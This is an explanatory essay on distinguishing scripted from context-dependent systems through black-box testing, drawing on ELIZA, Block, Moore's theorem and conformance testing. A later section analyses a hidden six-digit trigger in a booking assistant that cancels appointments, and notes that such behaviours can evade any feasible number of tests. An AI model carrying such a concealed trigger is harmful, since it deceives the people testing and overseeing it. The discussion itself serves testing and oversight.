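# Telling a fixed script from context-dependent behaviour without looking inside the system

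## What is the difference between a fixed script and behaviour that depends on context?

A fixed script is a stored sequence or table of outputs that a system produces without working anything out from the situation. Context is everything that could change the next output: the current input, earlier inputs and the surroundings. A recorded announcement at a railway station follows a script, while a receptionist who checks the diary before answering responds to context. Many systems are harder to classify, because a script can be long and well chosen, and an observer usually sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Psychologists have faced this problem with animals for more than a century, and philosophers have argued since 1950 about what it means for machines that hold a conversation. The problem now matters in practice because people use large language models, the programs behind chatbots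 such as ChatGPT, to help diagnose patients and teach children.

### A booking assistant in five builds

Suppose a clinic has a booking assistant on its website. A patient types "I'd like to see a doctor", and the assistant replies "Which day would suit you?" The patient types "Tuesday", and the assistant replies "Tuesday at 10:00 is free. Shall I book it?" The patient types "Yes, please", and the assistant replies "Booked. You will get a reminder by text." At least five quite different programs could produce this conversation.

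The simplest system stores three messages and sends them in a fixed sequence, one each time the patient presses return, whatever the patient has typed.

A lookup table stores each input with its output and retrieves the matching entry. For example, it might store one reply for "Tuesday" and another for "Thursday", and always answer "Yes, please" with "Booked".

A finite-state machine has a limited number of internal states, and its output and next state depend on its present state and input. The clinic's version has states such as "waiting for a day" and "waiting for a yes to Tuesday at 10:00". The state reflects some of the earlier messages, so "Yes, please" leads to a booking only after an offer.

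The fourth build runs on heuristics, simple rules that are often right because they rely on a feature that usually goes with the right output. One rule looks for the name of a weekday anywhere in the message and offers ten o'clock on that day, because the clinic is rarely full at that hour. Another takes "yes" as consent if the assistant has just made an offer. When neither rule applies, the program asks for a day.

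The last build stores a model of the calendar that includes the doctors' hours, the existing bookings and the length of each kind of appointment. It turns the patient's message into conditions, searches for times that meet them, and checks how each possible booking would affect the rest of the day. The calendar model serves as a small world model, meaning internal information that a system can use to predict the results of its actions.

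The five programs part company as soon as something in the conversation changes.

| Change | Fixed sequence | Lookup table | Finite-state machine | Heuristics | Calendar search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient answers "Thursday" | offers Tuesday | offers the stored Thursday time | offers the stored Thursday time | offers Thursday at 10:00 | offers a free time on Thursday |
| The patient opens with "Yes, please" | asks for a day | sends "Booked" | asks for a day | asks for a day | asks for a day |
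| The patient answers "Any day except Tuesday" | offers Tuesday | finds no entry, sends an error message | finds no entry, sends an error message | offers Tuesday | offers another day |
| Someone else has taken Tuesday at 10:00 | offers it anyway | offers it anyway | offers it anyway | offers it anyway | offers the next free time |

### Whether the output changes, and how

Whether a system's output changes with the context is a separate question from the mechanism that changes it, meaning the steps by which the system turns inputs into outputs. The lookup table's replies change with the patient's message, and the finite-state machine's replies change with earlier messages too, yet a programmer typed every one of those replies beforehand. Both are scripts that depend on context. The proper contrast to a script is therefore a system that works out its reply, and dependence on context alone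 does not show that a system does this. The heuristics fall in between, because they put a reply together on the spot but use a clue that usually, but not always, points to the right answer.

What each build's reply depends on can be written as a function:

- fixed sequence: reply = f(number of messages so far)
- lookup table: reply = f(current message)
- finite-state machine: reply = f(state, current message), and next state = g(state, current message)
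- heuristics: reply = f(a few features of the current message, last reply)
- calendar search: reply = f(all messages so far, calendar)

In every line the function stays the same from one patient to the next. The same is true of language models and of all deterministic programs, which give the same outputs whenever they start from the same state and receive the same inputs. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model processes text. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing one input. Once the developer freezes the weights, only the activations vary with the input. The model applies the same function to any text it receives and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. If the surrounding software always takes the most probable piece, the same text leads to the same reply, barring small numerical differences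 between runs. If the software picks at random according to the probabilities, the replies vary even though the function stays the same.

The complaint that a machine "only follows its program" is therefore true of all five builds and can't distinguish between them. "Fixed" is a useful term only if it describes a rule that retrieves stored outputs rather than one that computes an output from the situation. The philosopher Ned Block made much the same distinction in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was answering the objection that any machine's intelligence is really its programmers' intelligence. He argued that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and problem-solving would have its own intelligence, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents had a large part in producing it. But when a machine retrieves a stored pun, a programmer thought of that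 pun.

### What the mechanism decides

A query is an input that a tester chooses, together with the output it produces. Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs, which patients on the clinic's website have. A tester who had seen only the Tuesday conversation could not tell which build was running, and so could not predict what would happen on a morning when someone else had already taken ten o'clock. That depends on the mechanism, and so does the way the system fails. Given "Any day except Tuesday", the lookup table returns an error message, which the patient will notice, whereas the heuristics produce a fluent reply offering Tuesday.

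Amir Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, makes the same point about AI systems in use. A diagnostic tool that works through what a patient's symptoms mean in combination can handle a combination that isn't in the medical literature. A tool that matches patients to earlier cases may miss the diagnosis, even though the two tools could have had identical records until then. He suggests that a system has memorised "something like a script" if what it has learned fails to carry over to related problems in a new field.

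Konigsberg states the difficulty formally. For any output *o*, there is a set *M(o)* of mechanisms that could have produced it, and an evaluation that records *o* does not record which of them did. He considers this a structural limit that no better benchmark (a standard set of test questions) could remove. That seems too strong, at least as a claim about behavioural evidence in general, because one of his own remedies is to alter inputs systematically to find out what a system is sensitive to, and a tester can do this with queries alone. The first three changes in the table above are enough to tell all five booking assistants apart, but only because the tester already has a short list of candidates and knows that the right one is on it.

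### Does the mechanism matter for any other reason?

If a programmer stored the calendar program's reply to every possible combination of messages and bookings in a table, the table and the search would give the same reply in every situation. Knowing which mechanism was in use would then no longer help anyone predict a reply. Philosophers disagree about whether the difference in mechanism would still matter in any other way.

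In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with what is now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If the judge cannot, the machine passes, however it produced its replies. Most commentators treat this as a practical simplification, but Konigsberg reads it as a decision to count only behaviour, and not internal processes, as evidence. Turing's defence was that nobody can inspect another person's mind either, so behaviour is all there is to go on in both cases. As Konigsberg replies, though, the cases differ. When a machine reports a pain, the listener has only its words to go on, whereas when a person does, the listener also knows that the speaker has a nervous system, had a childhood in which to learn what pain is, and shares the listener's evolutionary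 history.

Block tried to show that no behavioural criterion could be sufficient, even one much better than Turing's. Because judges can be gullible or prejudiced, he dropped the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. A disposition amounts to a list of conditionals such as "if input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". A capacity adds an internal condition: "if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". A paralysed person, or a clever one pretending to be stupid, lacks the disposition to reply sensibly but keeps the capacity, so the revised definition rightly counts both as intelligent. Block's objection is that it also counts a machine that retrieves its replies from a store of prewritten conversations, which he wrote "has the intelligence of a toaster".

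Block called the resulting position psychologism. It holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it. Two systems could therefore match in everything they do and would have done under other conditions, and one could be intelligent while the other was not. Psychologism rules out at least one kind of processing but does not require any particular kind. Block imagined Martians who trade with humans and write for human journals, but turn out to have psychological mechanisms very different from those of humans. He thought it would be plain chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

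Block used an example to answer the charge that he was simply giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. A chess player called Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second on one board and first on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the opposite board. His chess is brilliant, but anyone who learns his method stops giving him credit for it. So people already accept that good performance can mislead when it echoes somebody else's intelligence. This seems right about Jones, but it doesn't explain what a system would need in order not to be an echo. Block admitted this gap. He said that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, and that he wished he could say more about what that richness is.

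In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Alex Grzankowski (2024) applied the argument to language models. A year earlier, Microsoft researchers had given GPT-4, then a leading model, tasks based on psychological research into intelligence, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski objected that they had studied only inputs and outputs. He recommended examining a model's activations and weights to find out what it represents and which steps it carries out.

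A tester can ask questions that no script would cover, and Grzankowski accepts that GPT models look flexible in a way that a stored script does not explain. He thinks a second worry remains, which comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's story about an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable, learns the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages, and starts answering them itself. The octopus has no script, but what the signals mean plays no part in how it handles them, and Grzankowski holds that cognition requires a system to handle signals because of what they mean. On his view, showing that a system is not running a script answers only half of the question.

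Grzankowski also gives a case where the mechanism seems to matter morally. Two models assess mortgage applications, and neither has ever approved a Hispanic American applicant. One responds to an odd, financially irrelevant property that by chance coincides perfectly with being Hispanic American. The other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it. He would shut both down, but he regards only the second as implementing bigotry. The example is persuasive, though this may be partly because knowing the mechanism helps predict behaviour, since the two models would treat people differently as soon as the coincidence ended.

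Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends the opposite view, that input-output architecture is enough for beliefs, desires and intelligence. This architecture is the way the states of a brain's output surface (the neurons that drive the body) depend on earlier states of its input surface (the neurons that receive signals from the senses). He thinks any system with the same dependencies has the same beliefs and desires, whatever wiring lies in between. His first argument is that cognitive features are whatever is primarily responsible for intelligent-looking behaviour, and in people the brain's input-output features have that role. His second is that natural selection favoured brains for the behaviour they produced, and favoured particular wiring mainly as a means to that behaviour. Pelczar concedes that neither argument is conclusive, because an opponent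 can say that thinking consists partly in how the brain does its job. His case also rests on the claim that nobody has given a good reason to think so.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson give the reason that bears most directly on scripts. They hold that a look-up system cannot think because it is static, with nearly all of it written down in advance. Pelczar answers with a workbook of linked spreadsheets. Each sheet pairs inputs with outputs and gives the number of the sheet to open next. A single sheet would always return the same output to the same input, so it could never learn. With linked sheets, the response to an input depends on what came before, as it does in the clinic's finite-state machine. To address the point about writing in advance, Pelczar imagines a demon who, before a person's birth, wrote down every way in which that person's brain could respond at each moment.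 He argues that the existence of this notebook would not stop the person from thinking, and that the person would still think if the demon consulted it to move the brain from each state to the next. A reader persuaded by Block's chess player could accept the first claim and reject the second, because the demon would then be using the notebook to do what the brain used to do.

Even on Pelczar's view, a convincing conversation would not be enough. His condition covers how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, and a tester with black-box access sees only a small sample of those. He does not think anyone can yet judge that existing language models have beliefs or desires.

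## How can simple rules produce replies that look flexible?

Simple rules can look flexible to someone who sees only a sample of behaviour, because much of the variety in the sample may come from outside the rules. It may come from the words people type, the surroundings, a loose match between new questions and old answers, or the reader's effort to make sense of a reply.

### ELIZA's use of the patient's words

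*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program of the same name that held typed conversations. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who keeps patients talking largely by reflecting their own remarks back to them. Weizenbaum called such a set of rules a "script", but it differs from a fixed script because it contains keywords and patterns, along with half-finished sentences that the patient's own words complete. ELIZA is therefore closest to the heuristics build of the clinic's booking assistant.

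The program handles a message in five steps:

1. It scans the message from left to right for keywords, each of which has a rank, and works with the highest-ranking one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I". The program can therefore ask "Who in particular are you thinking of" instead of replying "You say you know everybody laughed at you".
2. It cuts the message down to a single phrase. At a comma or full stop, it deletes everything after that point if it has already found a keyword, and everything before it if it has not.
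3. It swaps pronouns during the same scan, so that "my" becomes "your", "me" becomes "you" and "you" becomes "I". "You don't argue with me" turns into "I don't argue with you".
4. It tries the patterns that belong to the keyword until one fits. The pattern (0 I 0 YOU) fits any text that contains "I" and ends in "you", because each 0 stands for any number of words. It divides the text into four numbered pieces, and the third piece here is "don't argue with".
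5. It fills a template. "Why do you think I 3 you" takes in the third piece and becomes "Why do you think I don't argue with you". Most patterns have several templates, and the program goes through all of them before it repeats one.

In the conversation Weizenbaum published, a young woman says early on, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The rules in his script turn that message into a reply as follows.

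| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Reach the comma without finding a keyword | delete "Well," |
| Find the keyword | "my", rank 2 |
| Swap pronouns | your boyfriend made you come here |
| Try the first pattern: "your", then a family word such as "mother" | no match |
| Try the second pattern: "your" with anything on either side | piece 3 is "boyfriend made you come here" |
| Fill the first template, "Your 3" | "Your boyfriend made you come here" |
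| Fill a second template and store the result | "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your" + piece 3 |

ELIZA stores a sentence whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword, but prints nothing from the store at the time. Twelve messages after the sentence about her boyfriend, the patient types only "Bullies", which is not a keyword in the script. ELIZA usually responds to a message without keywords by printing a neutral remark such as "Please go on", but if a counter inside the program is in the right state, it prints the oldest sentence in the store instead. The patient has used "my" several times by then, but the sentence about the boyfriend is the oldest, so ELIZA prints a question about whether the bullies have anything to do with the boyfriend who made her come there.

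Nothing in the program connects a fear of bullies with the complaint that began the session, although this line seems to, which makes it look like memory and even insight. The program would have asked the same question at that point in response to an unrelated word such as "Cauliflower". If the counter had been in a different state, the program would have answered "Bullies" with the first neutral remark on the script's list, "I am not sure I understand you fully".

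Weizenbaum (1967) wrote in a follow-up paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, that any continuity readers had noticed in the dialogue was an illusion, apart from that last reply. This is nearly right. Every other reply responds to the message just before it, but the program also keeps track of which template it used last. Four of the patient's remarks about her parents trigger the family pattern. ELIZA first asks to hear more about her family, then asks who else in the family takes care of her, then says "Your father", and finally asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father. These are the pattern's four templates, in the order the script lists them, though a reader may see a therapist moving from the family in general to the father in particular.

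Even a choice that seems random can depend on the patient's words. The 1966 paper says that ELIZA picks at random among four templates when it stores a remark. Hay reports in *A Certain Counting Mechanism* that an early version of the code, which researchers recovered from Weizenbaum's papers, computes a number from the last word typed and uses it to pick the template.

*ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes running the recovered code on an emulated 1960s computer. With the 1966 script, it reproduced the published dialogue except in two places, because the recovered code was an early version that lacked a function the script needed. In one of these places, it answered "You are like my father in some ways" with "= DIT", the script's label for its list of stock questions about likeness. The full program replies with a question from that list, "What resemblance do you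 see".

Other failures show how little information about language the program needs. When Lane and colleagues typed "my foot itches", ELIZA gave the sensible reply "Why do you say your foot itches". When they typed "your foot itches", it replied "Why are you concerned over my foot itches", because that template suits "my foot" but not a whole clause. A message containing a number, such as "you are 999 today", crashed it.

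The good sense in ELIZA's replies came partly from Weizenbaum. He gave "everybody" a high rank because he had noticed that people who talk about everybody usually have someone specific in mind. He conceded that the script was, in this loose sense, a model of some aspects of the world. As with the stored pun in Block's example, a programmer had the idea first, although ELIZA applies it to sentences Weizenbaum never saw.

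By 1967 Weizenbaum had also given the script a limited way to follow a conversation. After a pattern matches, the program can apply a different set of rules to the next message. If it has just asked whether a reason is the real one, it treats "maybe" as a no and asks for a better reason, but in a conversation about headaches it treats "maybe" as a yes. Weizenbaum wrote the rules for both cases in advance.

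### An ant on a beach and two vehicles near a lamp

The behaviour of an animal or a robot can vary with the ground it moves over, just as ELIZA's replies vary with the text it receives. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, used the example of an ant walking home across a beach. The ant turns aside for pebbles and steep little slopes, so its path is a complicated curve. Simon argued that this complexity comes mostly from the beach.

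Suppose a much simpler ant only has to reach some grass to the north, and has two rules. It steps north if the way is clear, and otherwise it steps east. On smooth sand it reaches the grass in six steps north. On a beach with pebbles, the same rules might take it north, east, north, north, east, east, north, north, north. It steps east only when a pebble lies to the north, so its path partly shows where the pebbles were.

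Simon suggested that the same might be true of people, whose behaviour over time could be complicated mainly because their environment is. The ant example doesn't establish this. A winding path is poor evidence of a complicated ant, but it doesn't rule one out, since an ant with a detailed map of the beach could have walked the same path. Smoothing the sand would not distinguish a simple ant from one with a map, because both would then walk straight. A tester would need a beach where planning ahead helps, such as one with a dead end that the map would show.

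The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made the point with imaginary machines in *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. The more light a sensor receives, the faster the motor connected to it turns. Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 8 and the right sensor reads 5.

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | What happens |
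|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor drives the wheel on its own side | 8 | 5 | the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp |
| Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side | 5 | 8 | the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp |

The first vehicle slows down as it moves into dimmer light, so it seems to fear the lamp and relax once it has got away. The second speeds up as the light grows stronger and drives into the lamp, as if attacking it. Braitenberg called the first a coward and the second aggressive, but the two machines have the same parts and differ only in whether the wires cross.

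Describing the first vehicle as afraid works for many starting positions, but not all. If it points exactly at the lamp, both sensors give the same reading, both wheels turn at the same speed, and the vehicle drives straight into the lamp. Anyone who knows the wiring can predict this, but a person who has only watched the vehicle flee would expect it to turn. Braitenberg thought that inventing such machines was much easier than working out their wiring from their behaviour, and that people who try to work out the wiring tend to overestimate how complicated it is.

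A tester can also be part of the surroundings. For example, the horse Clever Hans gave answers to sums that depended on his questioners' posture.

### The nearest stored reply

The clinic's lookup table failed whenever a patient typed something that was not in it. Retrieval by similarity avoids this by comparing a new question with every stored question and returning the reply to the closest one. The replies are still stored whole, but the program can now respond to any question.

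One simple measure of similarity between two sentences is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Suppose the clinic stores three questions, and two patients type sentences that are not among them.

| Stored question | Stored reply | "Where can I leave my bicycle?" | "I do not want to cancel my appointment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can I park my car? | There is space behind the clinic. | 4/8 = 0.50 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
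| How do I cancel my appointment? | Ring reception and they will cancel it. | 2/10 = 0.20 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| What should I bring to my appointment? | Bring photo identification. | 2/11 = 0.18 | 4/11 = 0.36 |

The patient who asks about a bicycle is told there is space behind the clinic. The reply fits, although the program contains nothing about bicycles. The patient could easily think the program had worked out that bicycles, like cars, need somewhere to park, but it had only counted the words "where", "can", "I" and "my". The other patient wants to keep an appointment but gets instructions for cancelling it, because the measure gives "not" no more weight than any other word.

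The wrong reply scores higher than the right one, so a cut-off strict enough to block it would also block the right reply. The problem is even clearer with "Where can I leave my cat?", which scores exactly the same as the question about the bicycle and gets a reply telling the owner to leave the cat behind the clinic.

A better measure of similarity uses a neural network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. A program that compares those lists may well separate bicycles from cats. Changing the measure changes which questions fail and makes the comparison do more of the processing. But with any measure, the program can only return a reply that somebody wrote for a different question. Its success depends on having replies that suit many situations, as "There is space behind the clinic" does.

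### The reader's share

Retrieval of this kind often succeeds because patients read slightly odd replies generously. Weizenbaum relied on the same generosity when he made ELIZA imitate a therapist. He chose a psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker makes this assumption, whether or not it is true, and then defends it by crediting the listener with knowledge and reasoning ability.

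Users also contributed to DOCTOR's apparent competence by staying in a role. Before their first conversation, they were told to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of that role. Weizenbaum found it remarkable how quickly the replies deteriorated when someone did. The instructions kept the conversation to messages that the script could handle.

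Even so, the effect on users surprised Weizenbaum. Some were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine, but when she tried it, she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. In 1967 he took her request as a sign of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding. By 1976 he had drawn a stronger conclusion, writing in his book of that year that very short exposure to a fairly simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024).

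The story about the secretary is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. She may not have wanted her employer to read what she typed, just as people may want privacy while writing a diary without thinking the diary understands them. The users who insisted that ELIZA was human are better evidence, but Weizenbaum did not report how many there were or what they had typed. He treated the matter as a question for experiment, and asked how a tester could degrade ELIZA's performance step by step to find the point at which people stop believing in it. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines, including the role of interpretation and misinterpretation, and did not set out to invent the chatbot.

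The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, quoted by the Eliza Archaeology project, wrote that a little interactivity leads people to "project our own complexity onto the undeserving object". Weizenbaum expected people to excuse an odd reply up to a point, and sometimes even to think more highly of their conversational partner because of it. But if the excuses became too many or contradicted each other, the impression of understanding could collapse.

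Selective retelling adds to this generosity, since people repeat the exchanges that struck them and forget the dull ones. Most people who know ELIZA know it from one conversation, which went through some editing. The Eliza Archaeology project found several versions in the MIT archive, including hand-edited ones. In a version from March 1965, the patient says "He's right" where the published text has "It's true", and she never mentions her mother. The project thinks Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one conversation. ELIZA's replies seem to be genuine, because the recovered program gives nearly all of them when it receives the published messages. But a conversation chosen and polished for print is weak evidence of how often ELIZA did so well.

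### Variety and the complexity of the mechanism

In all of these cases the variety comes from the input, the surroundings or the reader, so variety alone does not measure how complex the mechanism is. If a deterministic system's output is *o* = *f*(*i*, *s*), where *i* is the input and *s* the internal state, the system cannot produce more different outputs than there are different pairs of *i* and *s*. Even a very simple program that only repeats what it receives produces as many different outputs as it gets different inputs.

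Much of the variety in DOCTOR's replies comes from the user's input, so it disappears when the input stays the same. Lane and colleagues typed "your spoon is too big" four times in a row. ELIZA gave four replies that differed only in how they began, such as "What about your own spoon is too big" and "Really, my spoon is too big". A fifth attempt would have started the cycle again. But this test cannot show that a mechanism is simple, because the clinic's calendar program would also repeat the same answer to the same request as long as nobody changed the calendar.

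A more capable program can also produce less varied replies. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform and not merely the pattern-matching therapist people remember. The version Weizenbaum described in 1967 supports them, because it could store facts and carry out calculations. When a user asked for the area of a ball with a radius of 10, it proposed treating the ball as a circle. The user refused, so it proposed a sphere, and when the user agreed, it answered 1256.6359. Later the user told it that a globe was a sphere and a sphere was an object, and it worked out the area of a globe without asking any questions. Most of its answers consisted of "It's" and a number. They were much less varied than DOCTOR's replies, but the program had to combine several stored facts to produce them.

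## Can any finite number of tests identify what is inside?

No finite number of tests can identify a machine about which the tester knows nothing beforehand, as Edward Moore proved for finite-state machines in 1956. A tester who starts with a short list of candidates, or with a limit on the number of internal states, can do better, although the tests may take too long to run. Choosing the inputs also lets a tester learn more than someone who reads one published conversation, because the tester can repeat a message, or change one word of it, and compare the replies.

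### Moore's theorem

*Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines* (Soucha, 2019) describes a coin-operated turnstile, a machine small enough to follow completely. The turnstile has two inputs, a coin and a push on the bar, and two internal states, locked and unlocked. A coin produces no response, and a push shows whether the bar is locked or free. When the bar is locked, a push changes nothing and a coin unlocks it. When it is unlocked, more coins change nothing, and a push lets one person through and locks the bar again.

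Suppose a tester who has not seen the design inserts a coin and then pushes three times. The bar is free on the first push and locked on the next two. The smallest machine that fits this record has two states, like the turnstile, but its bar is free before anyone has paid and locks after the first push. Soucha presents this machine as the model a learning program would form from the same four inputs. A single push before anyone had paid would show that the model is wrong.

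Moore's theorem implies that some rival of this kind always remains. For any machine with *n* states and any finite set of tests, the rival can be the same machine with an added counter. The counter tracks how many inputs the machine has received, up to *N*, the number of inputs in the longest test. The rival gives the same outputs as the original for the first *N* inputs. After that, it gives the opposite output for every push, "free" for "locked" and "locked" for "free". It needs at most *n*(*N* + 1) states, so if no test of the turnstile is longer than 100 inputs, a machine with 202 states can pass them all and still be a different machine. A longer test would distinguish the two machines, but the same construction then works with a larger *N*.

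Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use essentially this argument to show that no finite set of tests is complete without some assumption about the machine. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, draws the consequence that observations can put a lower limit on the number of states in a system but never an upper one. The turnstile's bar was free at one push and locked at the next, so the turnstile must have at least two states, but the record is consistent with any larger number.

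The machine with the counter looks contrived, and an engineer would be right to think it unlikely, but Moore's theorem concerns which machines fit a record, not how probable they are. Fields accepts that scientists can keep building and testing models that contain only the states they have observed. He objects only to treating such a model as known to be complete. This seems right, but it means the engineer's confidence comes from knowing how people build turnstiles, not from the tests. Some ordinary faults also behave much like the counter. For example, a booking program that mishandles 29 February can run without error for nearly four years.

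### A trigger of six digits

Suppose the clinic's booking assistant has a similar fault. It asks for a six-digit patient number before it offers a time, and it works properly for every number except 402517, after which it cancels all the other appointments that day. A tester tries 10,000 of the 1,000,000 possible numbers at random.

Each random trial misses the trigger with probability 999,999/1,000,000. The probability that all 10,000 trials miss it is that fraction raised to the power of 10,000, or about 0.99, so the tester has about a 1% chance of finding the trigger. A 50% chance would take about 693,000 random trials. Trying the numbers one by one without repeats would be certain to find the trigger, and would take about 500,000 trials on average.

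The tester also learns very little from a clean result. If they thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of exactly one such trigger, 10,000 clean trials should lower that estimate only to 49.7%.

Each digit added to the trigger multiplies the search by ten but adds almost nothing to the program. If the assistant reads the digits one at a time, it needs only seven states to recognise the six-digit number, a starting state and one more after each correct digit. Computer scientists call such a machine a combination lock, and Moore used it as an example. Yannakakis, in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, states that for a lock with *d* possible inputs and *n* states, the tester must be prepared to try all *d*^(*n*−1) combinations, which is 10⁶ here. A tester who knows that the machine is a combination lock with seven states still faces the whole search.

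The search takes so long because a nearly correct number produces the same output as a completely wrong one. If the assistant paused noticeably after each correct digit, the tester could find the digits one by one in at most 60 tries.

Random testing has the same weakness in larger machines. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, point out that a tester who picks every input at random can get stuck in one part of a machine if only a narrow passage leads to the rest, and may then take exponentially long to reach a fault on the other side. They describe a guided version that keeps a partial record of what the tester has tried and gives priority to what is untried. This helps if the tester can recognise unexplored parts of the machine, but a combination lock gives no sign of them until the last correct digit is entered.

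Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, a builder can hide some behaviours so well that no feasible number of queries will find them.

### Testing with a limit on the number of states

Engineers who test communication equipment usually ask a narrower question than Moore's. They have a complete specification and want to know whether a black box behaves as specified, which is called conformance testing. Lee and Yannakakis assume that the box does not change during the test, accepts the same inputs as the specification and has no more states than it. They also assume the specification has no duplicate states and can be moved from any state to any other by some sequence of inputs.

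With these assumptions, three tests are enough for the turnstile, provided that the tester can return it to its starting state before each one.

| Inputs | Responses | What follows if the box has at most two states |
|---|---|---|
| push | locked | the starting state has a locked bar |
| coin, push, push, push | none, free, locked, locked | a coin leads to the other state, a push there leads back to the start, and a push at the start leaves the box where it is |
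| coin, coin, push | none, none, free | a second coin leaves the box in the unlocked state |

The tester has now checked what each input does in each state, so the box must behave exactly like the design. This conclusion depends on the limit on states. When the tester pushes the bar and finds it locked, they can conclude that the box is back in its starting state only because there is no third state it could be in.

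Soucha also describes a three-state turnstile that counts up to two coins, so two people can pass after two coins, whereas the design lets only one through. This turnstile passes all three tests. The tester would see the difference only by inserting two coins and then pushing twice, because the bar would be free both times.

The method works for any machine with *p* inputs and *n* states that the tester can reliably reset. The specification has *pn* transitions, because each of the *p* inputs leads somewhere from each of the *n* states. To check one transition, the tester takes these steps:

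1. Reset the box and send the inputs that should lead to the state where the transition begins. This takes at most *n* − 1 inputs.
2. Send the input that belongs to the transition and check the output.
3. Find out which state the box has reached by sending a separating sequence, a series of inputs to which two states respond differently. A separating sequence need not be longer than *n* − 1 inputs.
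4. Repeat the whole procedure with other separating sequences, up to *n* − 1 in all, until the outputs rule out every state except the right one.

Multiplying *pn* transitions by about *n* repetitions of about 2*n* inputs each gives a total on the order of *pn*³ inputs. Lee and Yannakakis report the same bound, O(*pn*³), and add that in general it can be improved only by a constant factor, since for some specifications every test that catches all the faults has a length on that order.

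The required test length rises steeply if the box may have more states than the specification. Soucha and Bogdanov (2018) explain in *SPYH-method* that if the box may have *k* extra states, the tester has to try every possible sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs from every known state, because a faulty state could lie at the end of any of them. Yannakakis puts the extra factor at *p*^*k*, where *p* is the number of inputs. Suppose the specification for the clinic's assistant has ten states and distinguishes 20 kinds of message. Leaving out constant factors, the test lengths are roughly as follows.

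| Possible extra states | Inputs needed | Time at 1,000 inputs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20 seconds |
| 1 | 400,000 | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 8 million | 2 hours |
| 3 | 160 million | 2 days |
| 5 | 64 billion | 2 years |

A box that passes has earned a conditional guarantee. Either it behaves as specified, or it has more states than the tester allowed for.

Vaandrager and Melse doubt that a tester can usually justify a small limit. Each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. In the clinic's calendar program, a week with 40 appointment slots, each free or taken, has more than a trillion possible states.

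Vaandrager and Melse assume that a few inputs are enough to reach any extra state from situations that the specification covers, rather than limiting how many extra states there are. This allows for far more extra states, because their possible number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Vaandrager and Melse proved that two established ways of generating tests already catch every fault of this kind. Three others can miss some, including the SPYH-method, which Soucha and Bogdanov designed to produce smaller sets of tests. A smaller set of tests that catches every fault under one assumption can therefore miss faults under another.

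The new assumption suits accidental faults that lie close to normal use. It does not help find the six-digit trigger, which lies six inputs away from normal use when the assistant reads digits one at a time. A tester who allows for faults at that distance must again try a million sequences.

Lee and Yannakakis write that a complete test is too long to be practical even for medium-sized machines, and that a common substitute is to use every transition in the specification at least once. Soucha shows how this can fail. On the turnstile, the tests "push", "coin, coin" and "coin, push" use every transition. A faulty turnstile in which a second coin locks the bar again would still pass, because none of these tests includes a push after the second coin.

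The length of each uninterrupted run matters as well as the number of runs. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* points out that resets split a test into shorter sequences, which may make faults involving extra states harder to find. If the booking assistant goes wrong only after a thousand messages without a restart, a tester who restarts it every ten messages will never see the fault.

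### Starting without a specification

Someone testing an unfamiliar system usually has no specification to compare it with. Learning algorithms can build one from queries. Yannakakis describes a method by Dana Angluin that efficiently learns a machine with a reset, but it also needs a teacher. The teacher either confirms the model the algorithm proposes or supplies an input sequence on which the model is wrong. A tester with a black box has no such teacher. According to Soucha, people usually substitute a set of conformance tests, so the final confirmation again depends on a limit on the number of states.

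The problem is much easier when the tester has a short list of candidates. Suppose the tester knows that the box contains one of *N* fully described machines, that no two of them behave identically, and that the box can be reset. For any two machines still on the list, some input sequence produces different outputs. Running that sequence on the box rules out at least one of the two, so *N* − 1 tests are always enough. The five builds of the booking assistant formed such a list.

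### Why one changed output is worth more than many unchanged ones

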